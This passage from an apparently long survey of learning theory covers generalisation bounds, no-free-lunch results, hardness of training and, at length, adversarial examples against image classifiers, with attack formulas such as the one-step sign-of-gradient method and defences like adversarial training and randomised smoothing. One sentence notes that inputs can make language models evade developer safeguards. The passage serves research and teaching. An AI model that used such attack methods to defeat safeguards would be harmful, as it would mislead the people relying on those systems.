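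Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all the moved points wrong. They conjectured that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the training points. New inputs rarely land in those irregularities, but uniform convergence bounds have to account for them.

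The example has limits, some of which Nagarajan and Kolter state. It does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It also concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far a rule's training error can be above or below its true error. The example shows a good rule looking bad on an unlucky dataset, but a builder needs protection against bad rules that look good. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques prove two-sided bounds and are hard to make purely one-sided.

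Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy answered in 2020 with *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They proposed to compare the trained function h with a better-behaved substitute g:

true error of h = true error of g + (true error of h − true error of g)

Uniform convergence need only apply to g, and a separate argument can limit the difference between g and h. In the linear example, g can be h with its noise weights set to zero. It then depends only on the few signal coordinates, so a standard bound for g is small. By step 2, the noise almost never outweighs the signal, and g and h give different answers only when it does. Nagarajan and Kolter had also considered this substitute, but objected that a bound for g does not by itself explain why h works, and that uniform convergence cannot close the gap between the two.

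Both sides agree on the mathematics. The defence shows that uniform convergence can still form part of a proof in cases where it fails on its own. But the rest of the proof relied on knowing that the noise was random. Someone who trains a network on photographs does not know which part of the network is signal and which is noise, so the method is hard to use as a practical guarantee.

### Comparing the measures

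By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of quantities that were supposed to track generalisation. Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 of them in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying choices such as width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. They tested whether each measure put the networks in the right order, not whether it gave a non-vacuous bound. For each pair of networks, the one with the higher value should also have the larger generalisation gap. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

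Many measures based on norms did poorly, and some had negative scores, meaning that networks with worse values tended to generalize better. The most successful measures were based on sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Some simple statistics of training, such as gradient noise, were also informative. Because Jiang and colleagues controlled which choices varied, their results were stronger evidence than those from the handful of networks in a typical theory paper.

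In 2020, Dziugaite, Roy and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages over many comparisons can hide systematic failures. A measure might rank networks correctly whenever the learning rate changes and wrongly whenever the depth changes, and still get a respectable average. But a theory that claims to explain generalisation should hold in both cases. They therefore judged each measure by its worst performance across many kinds of comparison, and found none reliable by this standard. The average may still be good enough for a builder who only wants a rough indicator.

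### False theorems, vacuous bounds and wrong advice

None of these experiments showed a theorem to be false. The 1971 inequality guarantees that AlexNet's true error exceeds its training error by at most 333 percentage points, which is true of any network because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The lower bounds also hold, since there are sources of data on which a network of AlexNet's size would still fail after training on 1.2 million examples. Zhang and colleagues came close to making one when they randomised the labels of ImageNet.

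The bounds for large networks were vacuous, so they gave no reason to expect either success or failure. Dziugaite and Roy had computed non-vacuous bounds for some small networks by 2017, and others later did so for larger ones, so the theory was not permanently limited to vacuous bounds. Smaller values would not have been enough to make the norm-based bounds useful, because a bound that grows with more data also misleads anyone who uses it to compare two training sets.

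The advice to keep the number of parameters below the number of examples was wrong, in that builders who ignored it got better machines. It never followed from the theorems. An upper bound of 333% on the error is compatible with an actual error of 1%. To conclude from the lack of a guarantee that a network will overfit, one has to assume that the data are close to the worst case, or that training picks more or less arbitrarily among the functions that fit. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues had stopped counting weights in 1991, and Bartlett gave a theoretical reason for doing so in 1996. Experiments on double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as a network grows, later showed that the old advice could be right for medium-sized networks and wrong for very large ones.

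Broader advice to restrain a network held up better, since cropping, dropout and weight decay together raised Inception V3's accuracy on ImageNet by 18 percentage points. In 2012, the way builders guarded against overfitting mattered. Krizhevsky and colleagues varied their training data and added dropout, but kept all 60 million parameters. The old rule of ten examples per weight would have limited them to 120,000 parameters, only twice as many as LeCun's network had in 1998.

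## Worst-case guarantees and the structure of natural data

A PAC guarantee holds for every source of data and for every target function in the hypothesis class. In its usual form, it also covers every function that fits the training examples. Each of these requirements raises the number of examples needed, by an amount that can be worked out in small cases.

### The cost of each clause

To see the cost of covering every source, suppose inputs come in a common kind and a rare kind. The learner already knows the label of the common kind, but has to see the rare kind once to learn its label, and until then it guesses. If the rare kind makes up a share p of the source, the average error after n examples is

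p(1 − p)ⁿ/2

With p = 1%, the error is 0.18% after 100 examples and about 0.00002% after 1,000. A distribution-free guarantee must hold for every p. For 1,000 examples the worst p is about 0.1%, which gives an error of 0.018%, about 850 times the error at p = 1%. Because the worst source changes with the sample size, the guaranteed error falls only like 1/n, although the error on any fixed source falls exponentially.

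Allowing every possible target function can greatly increase the number of examples needed. Suppose each input is described by the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, giving 1,024 possible inputs, all equally common. If the label always equals the answer to one of the questions, or its opposite, there are 20 candidate functions. The finite-class formula for perfect fits then gives a requirement of 120 examples for an error of 5% with 95% confidence. If any labelling of the 1,024 inputs could be correct, each example gives information only about its own input's label, and reaching an average error of 5% takes about 2,360 random draws. With 100 questions, the two figures are 166 and about 3 × 10³⁰.

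Now suppose the label is the answer to the first of the ten questions, and the learner has seen the labels for half of the inputs. Then 2⁵¹² functions fit those labels, including one that is right everywhere and one that is wrong on every unseen input. A guarantee for every function that fits has to cover the one that is wrong on every unseen input, even if the learner tries single-question rules first and would almost certainly find the correct one.

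A bound can take such a preference into account. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use one that charges each function for the length of its description:

true error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

K is essentially the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. With 60,000 examples and δ = 5%, the added term is 7.6 percentage points for a function of 1,000 bits and 76 points for one of 100,000 bits. The number of parameters does not matter if the trained network can be compressed.

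### Learning curves for a fixed source

Builders usually have one source and can collect more data from it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, therefore fix the source before asking how fast the error falls. They point out that PAC theory describes only the upper envelope of the learning curves for all sources, which may look like none of them. In their definition, a class is learnable at the rate R if one method satisfies

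average true error ≤ C·R(cn) for all n

for every source that the class can fit perfectly. The constants C and c may differ from source to source, whereas PAC learning requires the same constants for all.

They proved that, apart from trivial classes, only three optimal rates are possible: exponential, like e^(−n); linear, like 1/n; or arbitrarily slow. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1 whether t must be a positive whole number or can be any real number, but the rate is exponential in the first case and linear in the second. To see why, suppose we keep asking for the label of an input that earlier answers haven't settled. If t can be any real number, we can always pick an x inside the interval where t may still lie, so either answer leaves infinitely many rules. If t must be a positive whole number, the first "yes" at x leaves at most x rules, so the questions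 eventually run out. A class has an exponential rate exactly when no plan of such questions can go on forever under every sequence of answers.

The classes with fast rates include some that PAC theory counts as unlearnable. In one example, the inputs form separate groups of one, two, three and more members, and a rule can label any subset of a single group as positive. The class shatters every group, so its VC dimension is infinite. Yet one positive example identifies the group, leaving only finitely many possible rules. The rate can also depend on the method, since for some classes a specially designed method has an exponential rate, while one that returns any function fitting the data can be arbitrarily slow. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found that methods that only minimise training error have four possible rates, including an additional rate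 of (log n)/n.

This theory allows both learning curves that Cohn and Tesauro measured in 1992 on tasks with the same VC dimension. But a builder can't use it to work out how many examples to collect, because C and c depend on the unknown source. Networks whose weights are 32-bit numbers form a finite class, and every finite class has an exponential rate if some function in it makes no errors. On MNIST, however, Nagarajan and Kolter measured an error that fell only like n^(−0.43). That measurement is compatible with an exponential rate, since the exponential fall may begin only after more examples than anyone will ever have.

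The shape of the learning curve over a practical range depends on the data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) analyses one model learner in different environments. If K items are equally common, its error after D examples is e^(−D/K). If the items' frequencies follow a power law, with a few common and most rare, its error follows a power law too.

### The hardness of training

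Theorists also proved worst-case results about computing time. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) considers a network with n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit. It shows that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, as is a version of the travelling-salesman problem. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and finding one for a single problem would give fast methods for all the others.

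Their proof turns a known hard problem, set splitting, into a training set. The task is to divide some elements into two parts so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one part. A small example has three elements and the listed subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

1. Label the input 000 positive.
2. Give each element a negative example with a single 1: 100, 010 and 001.
3. Give each listed subset a positive example with 1s for its members: 110 and 011.
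4. Each hidden unit draws a plane that cuts some of the negative points off from 000. Let the points behind one plane form the first part and the rest form the second.
5. If both members of {1, 2} were behind the same plane, their sum, 110, would be behind it too. But 110 is positive, so a correct network has to split the subset.

Here the solution puts element 2 in one part and elements 1 and 3 in the other. Six more examples in three extra dimensions rule out other ways for the output unit to combine the planes. A fast training method that always worked would therefore solve set splitting quickly.

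The result covers every possible training set, but only for a fixed kind of network. Blum and Rivest noted that a different network or a different encoding of the inputs might make the same examples easy. They gave a case in which training the three-unit network is NP-complete, but a single threshold unit can fit the same examples if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. Linear programming finds that unit's weights in polynomial time. A larger network can also help. With about as many hidden units as examples, the construction of Zhang and colleagues fits any labels quickly, so deciding whether suitable weights exist becomes trivial.

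Using a larger network does not avoid the cryptographic results. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that networks of threshold units with a small fixed number of layers can compute functions that no efficient method can learn, even if it may represent its answer in any form, unless someone can break ciphers such as RSA. Gradient descent's success on photographs does not contradict this result, because no cipher produced their labels, but the absence of a cipher does not explain the success. In 2026 Simon and colleagues still write that neural networks optimise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

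### Parity

The pessimism about gradient descent is justified for parities, a simple family of functions. The parity of a chosen set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities, one for each set. Their VC dimension is only 100, and by the finite-class formula, 1,447 examples are enough to reach 95% accuracy. If the labels contain no errors, a computer can find the right set quickly by solving linear equations.

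Gradient descent fails because it gets almost no signal. On random inputs, two different parities agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated. At each step, the gradient depends on the target through correlations between the labels and functions that the network's current weights determine. For any such function, scaled to an average square of 1, the squared correlations with all 2¹⁰⁰ parities add up to at most 1. A typical correlation is therefore no larger than about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵, and telling it apart from chance would take around 2¹⁰⁰ examples. The gradient looks practically the same whichever parity produced the labels. (If only two or three bits matter and the builder knows this, there are far fewer candidates, and training can succeed.)

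Gradient descent fails to learn parities over 100 bits, a class whose VC dimension is 100, yet it trained AlexNet, whose VC dimension may be in the billions, to recognise photographs.

### No free lunch

If no assumption about the target is allowed, every learner does equally badly. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measured error only on inputs outside the training set. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns a finite set of inputs with yes-or-no labels. For every learning method A and every training set S that leaves out at least one input,

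average over all possible targets of ( error of A(S) on the unseen inputs ) = ½

The no-free-lunch theorem takes an average that gives every labelling of the inputs the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Three mornings have eight possible histories. Each of the 128 possible prediction methods makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one. So a method that predicts tomorrow will be like today does no better on average than one that predicts the opposite. The theorem depends on how errors are counted, and Wolpert (1995) noted that some methods have an advantage under squared error.

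Wolpert also concluded that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together make a low error on unseen inputs probable. This is consistent with the 1971 inequality, which limits the probability that a low training error and a high true error occur together. If all labellings are equally likely, a small class will almost never fit a large sample, so the combination is rare. But when the class does fit, each unseen input is still equally likely to have either label.

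Learning theory has a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that does not average over targets and resembles the lower bound of Blumer and colleagues. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that, for any learner that sees m examples from a domain of 2m inputs, there is a target on which the learner has at least a 10% chance of an error rate of at least 10%, even though some function has zero error.

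Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all labellings equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data look like such random draws by using trained networks to compress the labels. The chance that n random bits can be compressed by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 bits. If a network gives the right label probability p, that label can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits, and the total also includes the compressed network and the decoding program. The labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tables they tried became much shorter, which practically rules out random labelling. They also fed tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into image networks, with one pixel for each value. The resulting bounds accounted for most of the measured accuracy, so an image network's inductive bias can suit data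 unrelated to images.

But compressibility alone does not make a task learnable. Any parity function over 100 bits can be specified by a short program and 100 bits, and a cipher by a short program and a key. Both have very low Kolmogorov complexity, yet gradient descent learns neither. Natural data must have some further structure that training can exploit. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that this structure comes from physics, because physical processes tend to be local and symmetric and to build complicated things from simpler ones in stages.

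### The random hierarchy model

Researchers have made the idea of building in stages precise enough to count examples. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, defined a family of artificial tasks called the random hierarchy model. In a simple version, each class can appear as any of m pairs of high-level features, just as a portrait might combine a face with a background. Each of those features can appear as any of m pairs of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Pairs that stand for the same feature are synonyms, and no pair stands for two different features. The rules are random but stay the same throughout a task. With n_c classes, the experiments showed that a network deeper than the hierarchy needs about

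P* ≈ n_c · m^L

examples to bring its error below a tenth of that of random guessing. The table applies the formula to eight classes, eight synonyms and a vocabulary of eight features at each level.

| Levels | Features per input | Examples for a deep network | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

On two-level tasks, networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the value in the last column just to reduce their error to 70% of the error from guessing.

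The formula comes from comparing a signal with sampling noise. The signal is that a pair of input features is somewhat more common in some classes than in others, and synonymous pairs share the same pattern. If each level has v features, the relative size of these differences is about √(mv/m^L). Estimating them from P examples has a relative error of about √(n_c·mv/P). The signal and the error are equal when P = n_c·m^L, and with more data the network can tell which pairs are synonyms. Replacing each pair with one symbol shared by all its synonyms halves the length of the input, and the next layer can repeat the step. When Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the inputs, the inner layers of trained networks stopped responding to the swaps at about this number of training examples.

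They then changed the rules so that low-level features were equally common in every class. The hierarchy remained, but deep networks did little better than guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two classes, two features and two synonyms, this altered task is the parity problem. Networks also failed on the original task when trained in a "lazy" regime, in which they do not learn new features. A suitable architecture therefore succeeds only when the data contain correlations and the training method can use them.

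For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which gives an estimate of roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples. This is comparable to what modern networks need, and far more realistic than any VC bound. But they chose those values because they seemed reasonable, not by measuring them, and a fourth level would multiply the estimate by 5 to 15. The sample counts for the model itself are also partly conjecture. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), which seeks proofs for deep networks, describes the earlier counts as based on numerical results and heuristic arguments. It adds that most theory still concerns networks of two or three layers, unstructured inputs, or both.

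### The case for worst-case analysis

An estimate from a model of the data is only as good as the model. Someone who expected the three-level task in the table would collect a little over 4,096 examples. If the low-level correlations turned out to be missing, the network would be guessing, and nothing in the formula would have warned of it. A worst-case guarantee requires no knowledge of the source, and no property of the source can make it fail more often than the stated δ. (It still assumes that the source stays the same, so it does not cover data that change after training.)

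Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the theory on philosophical grounds too. They argue that standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that expresses the builder's assumptions. Nobody can justify a method for all conceivable worlds, but learning theory can show that it does well relative to the chosen class. That is enough to justify minimising the training error rather than maximising it. The no-free-lunch theorem cannot justify this preference because it averages over all targets.

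Simon and colleagues report that the newer theories of deep learning favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, but also that no one has yet found a simple way to describe the distributions of real data. Until someone does, a builder who wants a guarantee can get one by testing the finished network on fresh examples. That guarantee keeps the clause about every source of data but drops the other two.

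## 2013–2026: Adversarial examples

A test on fresh examples says how well a network does on inputs from the same source as the test. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how little this covers once somebody is free to choose the input. They took a picture x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

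minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

They could solve this only approximately, but they found a suitable change for every picture they tried, on every network. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and people could hardly see it. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples.

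Random changes to an image cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units that misread 1.54% of the MNIST test digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel made it misread every training digit, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on them. Adversarial changes made for one network also fooled others. The researchers trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and enlarged the adversarial changes to 0.1. Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half fooled networks trained on the other half between 22% and 50% of the time, compared with about 3% for random noise of the same size.

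### Why the guarantees allow this

The theorems of Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Valiant limit the true error of a function h. An opponent exploits its robust error, which also counts an input x with label y as a mistake if a small change can make h wrong about it:

robust error = P( h(x + r) ≠ y for some change r of size at most ε )

A network can have a true error of 1.5% and a robust error near 100% without contradicting any theorem. The source almost never produces the altered pictures, so mistakes on them add almost nothing to the true error.

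The same assumption also fails in less hostile settings. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, warns that if a system's real inputs concentrate in a region that the training data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. If the new source produces no kind of input more than k times as often as the old one, an error of 1% on the old source can become at most k% on the new one. This bound is tolerable for k = 2 but useless for k = 100, and k has no limit when an opponent picks inputs that the old source almost never produces. Distribution-free guarantees do not help, because they allow any source but require it to stay the same.

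Theorists did study changes of source. In work published between 2006 and 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues bounded the error on a new source by the error on the old one plus two terms. The first measures how well functions built from the hypothesis class can tell the two sources apart, and the second is the lowest total error that a single function can reach on both. A builder can estimate the first term from unlabelled inputs but needs labels from the new source to estimate the second, and a builder preparing for an unknown opponent has neither inputs nor labels from that opponent.

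### What people knew before 2013

Learning theorists studied opponents early, but as a threat to the training data. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed a setting in which an opponent can replace a share β of the training examples with anything at all, but cannot tamper with the inputs the trained program later receives. They proved that no method can then guarantee an error below β/(1 − β), or about 5.3% if the opponent controls 5% of the examples.

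Researchers in computer security studied opponents who try to evade a classifier after it has been trained. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the sender, and the filter is designed to counter the changes that would work with the smallest penalty. In 2013, a few months before Szegedy and colleagues, Battista Biggio and colleagues published an attack that used gradients to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines and neural networks. They also altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7.

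Some people had therefore anticipated opponents who tamper with inputs. But no theorem had predicted that accurate image classifiers would fail on changes too small to see, that such a change would exist for almost every picture, or that the same change would often fool several networks. Valiant's remark that behaviour on unnatural inputs is irrelevant was at most a weak warning, since it gave no reason to expect failures so close to ordinary pictures.

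### Many small changes

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to every picture, as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation that already applies to linear rules. Suppose a rule computes the score w·x from n pixel values, and an opponent may change each value by ε. The most damaging choice is to move every value in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by

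ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all about equally large, they shift the score by only about εm√n.

A photograph with 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If the weights have size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, random changes shift the score by about 0.03, while the opponent shifts it by 10.5. Under a standard rule for turning scores into probabilities, a shift of 10.5 changes 99% confidence in the right answer into more than 99% confidence in the wrong one. The opponent's shift is √n times as large as the random one, or 388 times for this photograph and 28 times for an MNIST digit.

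Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear rule that told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, its error rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily. For a neural network they replaced the weights by the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

One such step, with no further search, made a network misread 89.4% of the test digits. The method would have worked badly if the network's output had curved sharply near each picture. The network also kept giving wrong answers further along the same direction, so adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than being scattered like the rational numbers among the reals. If different models learn similar weights, that could explain why an example that fools one can also fool another. When a deep network and a linear rule both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer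 84.6% of the time.

Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected to Goodfellow's argument in 2016 because a larger picture also has more pixels contributing to its own score, so the original score may grow as fast as the opponent's shift. High dimension therefore explains why an opponent can shift the score more than random noise does, but not why that shift is large enough to outweigh the original score. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around a picture. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions, but the path from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many of them, more than a path in a random direction did. Goodfellow's account is thus exact for linear rules and at best a rough approximation for deep networks.

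The linear case also shows that capacity control would not have prevented the problem. A linear rule on 784 pixels has a VC dimension of only 785. When Szegedy and colleagues applied extreme weight decay to a linear classifier, the change needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but its test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

### The cost of robust learning

After 2017, theorists asked the old questions about robust error instead of true error. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robustness can require much more data. In their simplest model, every input is a fixed pattern or its negative, plus random noise, and the label identifies which of the two was used. For example, the pattern could have a million values, each +1 or −1, with noise of size 20 added to each value.

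1. A learner stores a single example of the pattern and labels new inputs by whether they correlate with it. The pattern contributes about 1,000,000 to the score and the noise typically about 400,000 either way, so the rule is wrong about 0.6% of the time.
2. An opponent may change each value by 0.25. The stored example consists mostly of noise, and by pushing against its large values the opponent can shift the score by about 4,000,000. The rule now fails almost every time.
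3. If the learner averages 30 examples, much of the noise cancels. The opponent's largest shift falls to about 755,000, and the robust error is below 0.1%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in one model of noisy data, every learning method needs more examples for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy. If the noise grows with the number of values d in each input so that one example is still just enough for ordinary accuracy, the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly like √d. In a second model, with black-and-white inputs, the learner no longer needed extra examples once it rounded every value to black or white, so the need for them depends on the data.

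In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro showed that a class with finite VC dimension is still learnable in this stricter sense, whatever changes the opponent may make. In ordinary PAC learning, a learner can return any function from the class that fits the training examples. For the stricter kind, they found a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 for which every learner that returns a function from the class fails, even one that minimises the robust training error. Their own learner succeeds by using boosting to combine many functions into a vote, which need not belong to the class. The number of examples in their guarantee can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a network whose VC dimension runs to billions.

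### Useful but fragile features

Other researchers asked why training produces fragile networks, and Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues answered with a small model in 2018. It has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, that agrees with the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the label's direction. Their sum has an average of 300 in that direction and a standard deviation of 100, so a rule that uses the sum is right 99.9% of the time. If an opponent shifts each weak feature by 0.06 toward the other label, the weak features look like typical features of that label, and the rule is almost always wrong. A rule that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model any rule with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 19% of the time against such an opponent.

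Andrew Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real pictures in 2019. They altered each CIFAR-10 picture slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. Most of the labels now looked wrong to people. A new network trained only on these pictures nevertheless classified more than half of the ordinary test pictures correctly. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in natural pictures, even though people do not notice them. The same year, Preetum Nakkiran replied with adversarial examples that did not carry over to other networks. Training a new network on them did not help it classify ordinary pictures, so fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples.

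If Ilyas and colleagues are right about a large part of the problem, adversarial examples result partly from learning theory's goal of minimising true error. A learner with that goal should use every feature that predicts the label, even those an opponent can easily reverse.

### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke argued in 2021 that robustness also requires large networks. They considered a function that fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, as overparameterised networks do. Let L be the most that the function's output can change per unit of change in the input, so that a small L means a smooth function. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the argument has three steps:

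1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all typical inputs. The chance that one fixed function fits n noisy labels is therefore only about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A class with p parameters contains effectively about e^p different functions.
3. By the union bound, some function in the class is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least nd/L².

It follows that L is at least about √(nd/p). Roughly n parameters may be enough to fit the data, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. For MNIST that means 47 million parameters, where 60,000 might be enough for a rough fit. For AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs, nd is about 180 billion, or 3,000 times the number of parameters it had. (Bubeck and Sellke point out that real pictures vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the true requirement is probably lower.)

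The union bound, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis had used to argue for small classes, here gives a reason for very large ones. But the law makes size only a necessary condition for robustness, so networks with billions of parameters can still be fragile if nothing in their training encourages smoothness.

### Defences

The most widely used defence trains the network on the worst changes it can find. Aleksander Madry and colleagues put it in its standard form in 2017:

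minimise over θ the average over examples of ( the maximum over allowed changes r of L(θ; x + r, y) )

For each training picture, the builder alters the pixels in several small steps that raise the loss, pulling back any pixel that leaves the allowed range, and then updates the network on the altered picture. The formula comes from robust optimisation, an older branch of mathematics. One of its theorems justifies updating the network with the slope of the loss at the worst change, but it assumes that the builder has found that change, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. Madry and colleagues relied on the observation that searches from many starting points reached similar losses.

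Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on altered pictures, using their one-step method. This cut a network's error on digits altered this way from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. But Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues note in *MeanSparse* (2024) that networks trained against one-step changes often fail against stronger searches. Theory contributed a precise definition of the goal, which made it clear that a weak search during training was a shortcoming.

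Some of the old concerns about overfitting returned with this defence. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose robust test accuracy rose sharply when its builders lowered the step size after 100 passes through the data, then fell as training continued. Early stopping helps for the same reason it did in the 1990s, and more data also helps, as the result of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest.

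Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed where the training attack failed. Szegedy and colleagues had tried to find a guarantee by calculating an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The product of the limits for the eight layers is almost 800,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but one this large is uninformative, like a vacuous bound on the error.

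Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter obtained a useful guarantee in 2019 by changing the classifier. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise of size σ to many copies of a picture, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no change of total length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Moving the centre of the noise a short distance changes the probability of any outcome by a limited amount, whatever the network does inside. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16. The builder estimates p by counting answers, using the same coin-toss mathematics as a test-set bound, so the guarantee holds with high probability for one particular picture and requires no assumption about its source.

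On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of test pictures against changes of length up to 0.5. That limit is small, since changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 4/255 each, which is still hard to see, makes a change of length about 6.1. The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because each answer requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of the picture.

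### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's entries with ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust network for each image collection. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Collection | Allowed change per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network |
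|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Amini and colleagues hold all three records, and the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. They took networks that others had trained adversarially and suppressed small variations in the internal features, which added between 1.6 and 2.6 points. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a higher ImageNet figure of 71.0% under AutoAttack, from a network with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion images. These scores are upper limits on robust accuracy, because other attacks may find changes that AutoAttack misses.

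Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap on their own. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial pictures and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. In a small experiment, people also scored about 90% on the altered pictures, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original label. The benchmark therefore counts some reasonable answers as mistakes, so 100% is the wrong target.

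People can also craft inputs that make language models behave in ways their developers tried to prevent. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if there is no strong defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers, it may be impractical or even impossible to make such large models robust.

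## 2018–2026: Explaining why oversized networks generalise

Except on adversarial examples, large networks generalised better than the theory could explain, even when they had fitted every training label, including noisy ones. From 2018, theorists looked for an explanation by studying simpler models, especially linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the textbook U-shaped curve of test error to much larger models. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 10,000 MNIST digits, keeping its first-layer weights at random values, so training only fitted the output weights, by linear regression. With few hidden units, the test error followed the U. It then rose to a peak at 10,000 units, the number of training examples,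 where the network could just fit every label and was useless on new digits. With more units, the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. They called this shape "double descent" and used "interpolation threshold" for the point where a model can first fit its training data exactly.

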